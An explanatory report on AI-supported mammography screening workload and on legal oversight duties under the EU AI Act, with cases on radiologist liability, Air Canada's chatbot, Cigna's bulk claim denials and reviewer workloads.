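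The trial mainly tested whether fewer readings would leave more cancers to appear later. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The true rate with AI could plausibly be from 35% lower to 18% higher than without it. The upper end is just within the 20% increase the researchers had decided beforehand to accept, so AI-supported reading passed the test. The difference of 11 cancers could easily be chance, although Lund University's headline was "Fewer missed cancer cases".

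If all 76 additional cancers would otherwise have appeared as interval cancers, the gap between the groups would have been much larger than 11. Some would probably have been found at a later screening, and others might never have harmed the woman. It is somewhat reassuring that most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones, and that AI did not increase the detection of the low-grade, non-invasive cancers that doctors worry most about treating needlessly.

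### What 1,000 examinations require

Dividing the trial's counts by the number of women gives the work needed for 1,000 examinations, in rounded figures. A consensus meeting counts as two readings because two radiologists attend.

| Readings per 1,000 examinations | Double reading | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| First reading | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Second reading, for a score of 10 | – | 72 |
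| Second reading, for any other reason | 1,000 | 7 |
| Consensus meetings | 75 | 76 |
| Total | 2,075 | 1,155 |

AI therefore saves 920 readings. Lång and colleagues did not time the radiologists, but they assumed a pace of 50 examinations an hour, which would make the saving about 18 hours. In Norway's screening records, the average reading took 41 seconds, which would make it about ten and a half hours.

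Even a large cut in readings may not save a radiologist much time. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading mammograms?*, estimated that reading screening mammograms makes up 9% of the work of Norway's breast radiologists. The rest includes examining recalled women and patients with symptoms. If AI replaced one of the two readers for every examination, it would save 4.5% of the radiologists' total work, or about an hour and a half in a 35-hour week.

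Extra recalls could cancel out this saving, because each one takes a radiologist about an hour. Norway recalls 3.2% of the women it screens, and on Hovda and colleagues' assumptions, the time saved by removing a reader would be gone if that rate rose to about 4.9%. The increase in MASAI was much smaller. Its AI group had about 1.5 more recalls per 1,000 women, which would use up about an hour and a half of the saving.

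### Whether each reading became harder

AI mostly removed second readings of images that were probably normal, so difficult images make up a larger share of the remaining readings. In MASAI, examinations with a score of 10 accounted for about 13% of individual readings in the AI group and perhaps 7% in the other group.

German data indicate how much longer such images take to read. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covered 461,818 women in a programme where radiologists could choose whether to use an AI system. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations that the AI had tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the rest. When a radiologist judged an examination normal but the AI had rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted them to look again. Examinations in this highly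 suspicious category took a median of 99 seconds to read, but the alert appeared in fewer than one examination in 100.

If radiologists in MASAI needed 67 seconds for an examination with a score of 10 and 39 seconds for any other, the average reading would take about 4% longer in the AI group. Readings would have to take 80% longer to cancel the saving. The 4% is only a rough estimate, because the German study sorted examinations differently and measured no times in its control group, but it is far below 80%.

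The share of examinations that went to a consensus meeting was almost the same in both groups, at 3.8% and 3.7%. Lång and colleagues had worried that radiologists who read alone might become more anxious and ask for more of these meetings. By contrast, some of the managers who checked an "AI employee's" documents did pass their doubts on to colleagues more often.

Staying alert may be harder because low-scoring images rarely show cancer. Among the first 80,000 women, radiologists found 36 cancers in 36,815 examinations with scores of 1 to 9, or about one in 1,000, compared with about one in 200 under double reading. For scores of 1 to 7, the rate was one in 5,000. Radiologists could see the scores, and the researchers intended them to influence the reading, expecting fewer false alarms on low-risk images and fewer missed cancers on high-risk ones. But they warn that good results could lead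 people to rely on AI too much over time. A radiologist who has read thousands of low-scoring images without finding anything has little reason to expect a cancer in the next one, as in the Wharton model of increasingly reliable AI. The interval cancers give no sign that this did harm during the trial, which enrolled women for about 20 months, but radiologists may behave differently after working this way for ten years.

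### Why the load fell here

The number of mammograms depends on how many women a screening programme invites and how many attend, so AI does not increase it. At the software company, by contrast, AI helped each developer produce more code for colleagues to review. Eisemann and colleagues still expect the screening workload to grow because guidelines now recommend screening for some women in their forties and early seventies.

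Screening also had a second human reading that AI could replace. More than nine women in ten had one reading instead of two because of their AI score, which takes only a moment to look at. Adding AI while keeping both readings does not reduce the workload in this way. Hernström and colleagues describe a Spanish study of 11,998 women in which two radiologists read every examination with AI support. The radiologists found more cancers, but their workload did not fall. An office where only one person checks each document has no second check to remove, so it could reduce work as the Swedish programme did only by leaving some documents unchecked.

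A rule set in advance determined which examinations needed another reader, so radiologists did not have to spend time deciding this and could not skip the second reading because they were busy. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review of studies published between 2015 and 2025, attributes the reduction in reading to the threshold the programme chooses rather than to the technology itself. Reductions in the studies it covers ranged from about 38% to 63%, with the largest coming from a simulation.

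Finally, the researchers could find out whether the reduced checking was good enough. A cancer that a radiologist misses is usually found later, and Sweden's cancer registry records it. The researchers could also have stopped the trial if the AI group's detection rate had fallen to the safety limit of three cancers per 1,000 women. The software company cut back human review without any comparable record of the defects that got through.

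### Since the trial

Many Swedish regions have started using AI-supported reading, and more are likely to follow, according to Lund University. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple workflow settings* reports that it reduced reading by 33.5% and recalls by 20.5% in the screening programme of Denmark's Capital Region. A review, *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, reports that detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. These figures come from routine screening rather than a randomised trial, so other changes may have contributed, but they suggest that AI also reduces the reading load outside trials.

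Recalls fell by about a fifth in Denmark and in a US practice, rose by 13% in a Spanish programme, and hardly changed in the German study. The systematic review attributes these differences to where programmes set the threshold and how they settle disagreements between readers. Since recalls take much longer than readings, a programme that counts only readings could report a large reduction in workload even if its radiologists save no time.

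Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would happen if nobody read the examinations that AI tagged as normal, which made up 57% of the total. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls 15% lower. However, radiologists in the AI group found cancer in 20 women by reading examinations that AI had tagged as normal. No programme has tried leaving these examinations unread, and some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the system.

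None of this has solved the staff shortage. In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes a British trial called EDITH but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

### Burnout among radiologists who use AI

*Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Burnout* (2024) surveyed radiologists in 1,143 Chinese hospitals in 2023, and its results seem to point the other way. Of the 7,520 radiologists contacted, 6,726 replied, an unusually high 89%. About 3,000 of these used AI regularly. According to *Radiologist burnout*, a review article, 40.9% of the AI users were burnt out, compared with 38.6% of the others. Burnout was also more common among those who used AI more, and the added risk was greater for people who had a heavy workload or were reluctant to accept AI.

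The two groups differed to begin with. For example, 44% of AI users worked in eastern China, compared with 37% of non-users. The researchers corrected for such differences with *inverse probability weighting*, which counts a person more heavily if similar people are rare in their group. After weighting, 41% of each group worked in the east.

Weighting can balance only the characteristics researchers recorded. The survey was also cross-sectional, like the one on brain fry, so it cannot show whether AI use or exhaustion came first. A hospital with too many scans might buy AI because its radiologists are already exhausted, which would produce the same correlation as AI exhausting them. The association with heavier AI use fits either explanation, since the busiest departments may also use AI the most.

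Even if AI caused the whole difference, it would add 23 cases of burnout per 1,000 radiologists. Burnout among radiologists who did not use AI is a far larger problem, at 386 per 1,000.

The review discusses one later survey, by Fang and colleagues, of radiologists and scanner technologists in 68 public hospitals. That survey was also cross-sectional, so it has the same weakness. MASAI could have helped, but it did not measure well-being. If a programme introduces AI-supported reading at some sites first, it could ask its radiologists the same burnout questions before and after the change.

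The Chinese and Swedish results are compatible. The survey compared people who used AI with people who did not, regardless of how the AI affected the number of scans they had to read. An AI tool that marks possible tumours on images a radiologist has to read anyway may well add to the work, as the added risk among people with heavy workloads might suggest. In MASAI, AI reduced the number of readings radiologists had to do.

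### When a radiologist overrules the AI

AI-supported reading also concentrated accountability for missed cancers. Under double reading, at least two radiologists look at every woman's images. In the AI group, about 92% of women had a single reader unless the case went to a consensus meeting. Each radiologist was accountable for fewer women, but was usually the only one accountable for them.

The single reader also works with an AI score on record. In a 2025 experiment published in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues tested how this might affect a malpractice trial. They gave more than 1,300 people a hypothetical case in which a radiologist had missed an abnormality, and randomly varied what participants learned about AI. In some versions the radiologist had worked without AI. In others, AI had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also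 learned how often the AI made errors.

People judged the radiologist more harshly when AI had found what the radiologist missed. They were less likely to hold the radiologist liable when the AI had also found nothing wrong, according to Penn State. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein concluded that missing something AI correctly finds could be worse for radiologists than missing it with no AI at all. The radiologist's mistake and the patient's harm are the same in each case, so the extra blame comes from the AI's result.

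In a 2026 follow-up, the team told mock jurors about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed on a scan that AI had flagged as abnormal. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of jurors found the radiologist at fault when the radiologist had reviewed the scan only once after the flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist had reviewed it twice. Jurors evidently cared about how the radiologist had worked as well as the result. AJMC (2026) notes that the study cannot predict real verdicts, and that nobody knows whether a second review would also protect a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality.

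In screening, readers could take a second look at flagged images in a fraction of the time that AI saves. If both readers in MASAI looked again at every examination with a score of 10, they would add 144 looks per 1,000 women. At 67 seconds each, these would take about 2 hours and 40 minutes.

A radiologist can avoid the risk more completely by never overruling the AI. Radiology Business quotes a comment about "biases that are incentivizing radiologists not to disagree with AI". In breast screening, agreeing with a high score means recalling the woman, and most such recalls would be needless. Among the first 80,000 women in MASAI, 2,875 had a score of 10. Radiologists recalled 416 of them, of whom 208 had cancer, and cleared the other 2,459. A few of the women they cleared probably did have cancer, since earlier studies of the same AI system found that 45% of interval cancers had scored 10.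 If one of those women sued, her lawyer could show that the AI had rated her images high risk.

If fear of such a case led radiologists to recall 30% of the women they would otherwise have cleared, the extra work would use up all the time AI saved in this part of the trial. This assumes 50 readings an hour, which puts the saving at about 738 hours, and an hour of work for each recall. The recalled women would also go through more tests and a worrying wait.

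Radiologists in MASAI did not behave this way. False alarms were about equally common in both groups, and radiologists recalled only 39% of the women in the top 1% of risk, although they had been told to recall all but the obvious false alarms. But juries do not decide malpractice claims in Sweden, so the trial is weak evidence of what American radiologists would do.

Jurors in the 2025 experiment judged radiologists more harshly for disagreeing with the AI, but less so when told how often the AI is wrong, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* MASAI's figures may explain why. Only one woman in 14 with a score of 10 had a cancer that radiologists found at screening. A juror who doesn't know this may think a radiologist who overruled a high-risk score ignored a clear warning, when radiologists have to overrule such scores most of the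 time to avoid recalling thousands of healthy women. A hospital can use the error rate to defend its radiologists only if it tracks its own system's errors, because the rate depends on the threshold it has chosen and the women it screens.

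## Oversight duties in law, and staff who sign without time or authority

The Swedish screening trial set in advance how many radiologists would read each examination. The European Union's AI Act leaves most such staffing decisions to employers. Organisations that use a high-risk AI system must assign its oversight to competent people with authority, but the Act does not limit how many cases each person may have to check. Most of these duties will not apply until December 2027.

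*High-risk* systems include AI for certain uses in employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and AI safety components in some regulated products. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. A system that ranks job applicants is likely to be high-risk, but an agent that drafts price reports or writes code for a settings page usually is not. The oversight duties would therefore not cover much of the office work where AI has given people more to check.

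### What deployers and providers must do

*Article 26* of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the system's instructions for use, monitor how it works and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think using the system as instructed may create a serious risk, they must suspend its use and inform the company that built it and the authorities.

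The Act calls that company the *provider*. Under Article 14, also on the European Commission's website, the provider must build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what a system produces.

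These abilities largely match Passi and Singh's four conditions for effective oversight: knowledge, observation, control and the chance to intervene in time. But a person can have every ability on the Act's list and still not have enough time to use them.

Laux and Ruschemeier note that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, and they believe no earlier EU law explicitly mentioned a cognitive bias. They mainly object that the provider has the duty to make people aware of the bias, while the bias occurs at the deployer. Research links it to motivation and organisation as well as system design. A provider can put a warning on a recruiter's screen, for instance, but it cannot extend her deadline or halve the number of applications she has to review.

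The awareness duty is also hard to enforce. To prove that a recruiter relied too much on the AI, an authority would need to know what she should have decided without it, and for many such decisions nobody can establish the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that will accompany the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI. That would at least give providers more specific guidance than a general duty to enable awareness.

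In July 2026 the EU weakened a broader training duty, which had required employers to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) requires employers only to take measures that support this understanding, partly because the old duty burdened smaller companies. Under Article 26, which is stricter, the people a deployer assigns to oversee a high-risk system must still have the necessary training.

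### Whether the Act limits one person's load

Neither article sets a maximum number of cases per person or a minimum time per case. According to the unofficial guide *EU AI Act human oversight*, the Act specifies a number of people only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some police, migration and border work. Even this rule doesn't limit how many matches each person may have to check in a day.

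Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the oversight measures that the provider has specified. An employer could cite this to defend a heavy workload. An authority could answer that Article 14 requires systems that people can oversee "effectively", with measures that match the risk, and that "necessary support" must include enough time. The authority would have the better argument if a reviewer had two seconds per case, but the outcome would be much harder to predict at two minutes, because the Act doesn't specify how much time a reviewer must have.

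Providers could supply that figure. They must identify oversight measures for the deployer to carry out, and deployers must use the system according to its instructions. A provider could therefore state that one person should review no more than, say, 40 applications a day, and an employer who ignored this would risk breaching Article 26. But a provider that sets such a limit makes its product look more expensive to run than a competitor's.

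Some deployers will also have to put their oversight plans in writing. Public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and certain lenders and insurers must assess how a system may affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. According to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reproduces the amended law, the assessment must include how often the deployer will use the system and how it will carry out human oversight. The deployer then sends the results to the authority. The assessment would be a natural place to state how many cases each person will check, although the Act does not require this.

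IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that teams tend to point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight. A chart may show that a recruiter is responsible for the hiring system, but not that she has six hours a day for it or has been trained.

### When the duties start

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The July amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. According to the amending regulation, the delay was partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

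Older systems may be exempt for much longer. The text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* exempts systems already on the market or in use before the rules apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes. A private employer that installs a hiring system in November 2027 and never redesigns it may therefore have no duties under Article 26. The reach of the exemption will depend largely on how authorities interpret "significant changes", since providers update AI systems often.

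An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation, already offers some protection by restricting decisions that a machine makes alone and that significantly affect a person. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, explains that a token human review does not get around this rule. Regulators expect the reviewer to have the authority to overrule the decision and enough knowledge to weigh the relevant data. A recruiter who confirms rejections without opening the applications would probably not meet this standard. The regulation sets no minimum review time either, but an employer would struggle to call a review meaningful if the reviewer had no time to read the relevant data.

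### Who answers to customers and the public

When an automated system harms someone outside the organisation, that person usually makes a claim against the organisation. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Jake Moffatt had booked a flight after a grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot suggested that Moffatt could apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards, which was against Air Canada's policy.

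Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told the customer, Moffatt. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. It also rejected the argument that Moffatt could have found the correct policy on another page. Mondaq's *Airline ordered to compensate a BC man* reports that the tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and awarded damages of $650.88, roughly the difference between the two fares. The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts, but its reasoning is hard to fault, because customers cannot know which parts of a company's website the company will accept responsibility for.

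California has written a similar principle into law. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI cannot avoid liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The injured person still has to prove the case, and the defendant can still argue that it took reasonable care, that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was at fault. Blaming the employee who approved the AI's output would rarely help a company against the injured person, because employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work.

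An organisation's liability is separate from what happens to the employee afterwards. Moffatt did not have to identify anyone at Air Canada who had written or approved the chatbot's answer. If someone had, the airline could have paid the damages and then given that person a warning, and the tribunal's decision would have had no bearing on whether the warning was fair. Assembly Bill 316 likewise concerns claims by injured people, not workplace discipline. Making the organisation pay gives it a financial reason to check its systems properly, but does not stop a manager from punishing the reviewer who had the least time. Lawyers who sign court filings are an exception, since a judge can sanction them personally.

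Senior managers in British finance can also face personal consequences. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, banks, insurers and other financial firms must record which senior manager is responsible for each part of the business. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the Financial Conduct Authority can act against that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. People disagree about what counts as reasonable when the manager cannot fully explain how an AI system reaches its decisions.

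The FCA said in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI, because its existing rules covered it. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the authorities for waiting to see what happens. It recommended that the FCA publish guidance by the end of 2026 on matters including how much assurance senior managers need about the AI their firms use.

The regime has a clear advantage over a rule that holds the last reviewer responsible, because a senior manager can hire staff, reduce the number of cases or switch the system off, and the reviewer typically cannot. If the guidance mentioned workload, a manager who gave one person 500 AI-assisted loan decisions a day would struggle to claim that she had taken reasonable steps. However, managers might protect themselves by collecting more signatures from their staff, which would look like evidence of control even if nobody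 had time to read what they signed.

### Doctors who rejected claims in bulk

The US health insurer Cigna had doctors sign off on automated decisions too quickly to read them. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. At Cigna, a system called PXDX picked out claims to reject, and doctors signed the rejections in batches. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, an investigative news organisation. In March 2023 ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

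PXDX was a rule-based algorithm that compared the diagnosis on a claim with a list of the tests and procedures Cigna would cover for that diagnosis, and picked out claims that did not match. The case is evidence that a required human signature can become a formality when a system produces decisions faster than people can read them. Because PXDX was rule-based, the case is not evidence about how well AI works.

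The 300,000 claims take 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each. At two minutes each they would take 10,000 hours, which is full-time work for about 31 doctors over the two months. Cigna's saving therefore depended largely on the doctors not reading the claims, since reading them faster would have saved far less.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system checked the codes on common, low-cost procedures to help pay doctors faster, and did not use AI. It also said the check did not deny anyone care because it took place after treatment, and that doctors could correct the codes or appeal. Some of this is reasonable. If a claim has the wrong code, a doctor who studies the patient's file for ten minutes may well reach the same result as the algorithm. But a patient whose claim Cigna refuses may have to pay the bill, and many people will not take the time to appeal.

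The more serious problem is that a doctor's signature on a rejection suggests that a doctor considered the case. An insurer could instead tell patients openly that software had rejected the claim over a code and that a doctor would read any appeal.

In *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, one of several class actions against the company, patients argue that their insurance plans promised that a doctor would decide whether care was medically necessary. In March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed part of the case and let the rest continue. The ruling did not settle whether Cigna broke the law. Here too, the claim was against the organisation, not the doctors who had signed off on the denials.

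Article 14 might not have prevented this. The doctors presumably understood the claims, had the medical training and could have refused to sign. To show that their oversight was ineffective, an authority would have had to check how long they spent on the claims, which is easy if the deployer keeps timestamped logs. The logs that Article 26 requires deployers to keep may be more useful for this than anything in the Act about the reviewer's abilities.

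### Explaining a decision somebody else made

Other workers have time to deal with each case but no power over the result. *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) reports interviews with 16 US workers who regularly used AI at work. Six were doctors, five worked in banking or lending, and five either had an AI system direct their work or were expected to follow its recommendations. The study counts rule-based systems as AI, so a system like Cigna's could have qualified.

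The doctors kept the final say. They wanted the AI to show when it might be wrong, for example because of a poor-quality scan, so they could check it against their own judgement.

The finance workers had no such choice. An automated system approved or refused loans, and they had to tell the customer. One banker said customers ask her why they were refused, even though she did not make the decision. A loan officer described two friends in very similar situations. The system approved one and refused the other, and he could not tell them why. Two branch managers mentioned customers who went bankrupt after a medical-insurance problem or a natural disaster. The managers thought these circumstances should count, but they had little ability to add them to the system.

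Lee and colleagues call this *accountability-authority asymmetry*, meaning that workers remain accountable for outcomes after authority over those outcomes has moved partly or fully to the AI. The customer reasonably expects an answer from the person across the desk, although the bank chose the system and its rules.

In the third group, people often had authority on paper but were discouraged from using it. A recruiting director said his team usually followed the AI's recommendation, and that anyone who disagreed had to explain why, so "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". Restaurant workers said someone checked that they were following the AI's schedule. A supply-chain analyst argued that people who ignore the system disrupt everyone else's work. He has a point where tasks depend on each other, but a worker who sees only her own shift cannot judge whether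 her change would cause trouble.

Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system can disregard its output. The recruiting director's team could do that, but if agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a written defence in front of colleagues, people will probably disagree less often than they should, particularly when they are busy. An employer could test this by requiring a short reason for both choices for a few weeks and checking whether people then overrule the system more often.

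In the loan example, the Act's oversight duty can also leave out the employee who deals with the customer. A European bank could meet the requirement in Article 26 by assigning oversight of its lending system to a trained specialist at head office with full power to reverse decisions. The employee could still have no authority and perhaps no explanation of the decision. Lee and colleagues recommend giving such employees explanations they can pass on, including what the customer could change to get a different result, and a way to add circumstances the system lacked.

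Sixteen interviews cannot show how common any of this is, and the researchers did not speak to employers or customers. The examples of each kind of AI role also came almost entirely from one sector, so the researchers cannot tell whether the bankers' frustration comes from lacking authority or from something else about banking.

### Time and staffing as part of the job

Passi and Singh's advice to deployers, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, goes further than the AI Act on this point. They recommend that organisations require dedicated time, training and staffing for oversight, and treat it as part of the job instead of adding it informally to a full workload. They also recommend that organisations specify who can halt an agent, revoke its access to other systems, demand that it repeat a task, or contest its output before anyone relies on it. Under their advice,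 organisations would also decide in advance what counts as an incident and make access to the agent's records a condition of buying it.

Their fieldwork in the computational biology laboratory shows why time alone is not enough. In one task, an agent had to label when a walking fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. The lead researcher could check part of this in seconds by plotting the positions of the left and right front legs, which should move in opposition. If they do not, something has gone wrong.

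The same plot would not reveal another error. The programming language Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB numbers them from one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame. The code still runs and the graph looks plausible. A reviewer without the right knowledge could study it for an hour without finding the error, so an employer cannot make up for missing competence by allowing more time.

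The laboratory was an unusually good setting for finding such errors because its researchers were testing agents on repeatable tasks and reviewed the records afterwards, with no customer waiting. Most people who supervise agents have other work to finish, so they would probably need more help to notice the same problems. Passi and Singh did not test whether organisations that follow their advice catch more errors.

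### Checking one job

An employer can find out fairly quickly whether a reviewer's job is possible. Suppose a European retailer has an AI system that recommends rejecting 240 job applicants a day. One recruiter has six hours a day to confirm or overturn these recommendations, or a minute and a half per application. The company times a sample of careful checks and finds that each takes six minutes, because the system gives no reason and she has to read the whole application. At that rate, she can properly check 60 of the 240.

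She can overturn the AI's recommendations, but each time she must spend ten minutes writing a justification for the hiring manager, so she can save time only by agreeing with the AI. If the AI is wrong about 12 applicants a day and she overturns all 12, she spends two hours writing and has one minute left to read each application.

The recruiter's name is on every rejection. If an applicant sues the company and wins, the company pays the compensation and may then discipline the recruiter. The hiring director who decided that one person could handle 240 applications a day does not appear in the record. Naming the recruiter as the system's owner, as Wiles and colleagues recommend for AI agents, would make it clearer whom to ask but would not give her more time.

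The company could have the system display its reasons. The recruiter might then find that 160 of the 240 applicants lack a licence legally required for the post, which she can confirm in about a minute each. The other 80 would still need six minutes each. The company could also replace the long justification with a one-minute note and have a second recruiter share the work.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
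| Recommended rejections per day | 240 | 240 |
| Time needed to check them all | 24 hours | 10 hours 40 minutes |
| Time needed to overturn 12 | 2 hours | 12 minutes |
| Time available | 6 hours | 12 hours |
| Who answers for a wrong rejection | Recruiter | Recruiter who checked it |
| Who answers for the workload | Nobody | Hiring director |

The company would have needed five recruiters to check everything with the old method, but two can do it with the new one and have a little over an hour to spare. If a wrongly rejected applicant complains, it is reasonable to expect the recruiter to explain what she checked, because she had time to check it.

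That remains true only while the number and mix of recommendations stay about the same. At 300 recommendations a day with the same mix, the checks alone would take 13 hours 20 minutes. The recruiters therefore also need the authority to leave applications until the next day, and the director has to answer for the delay.
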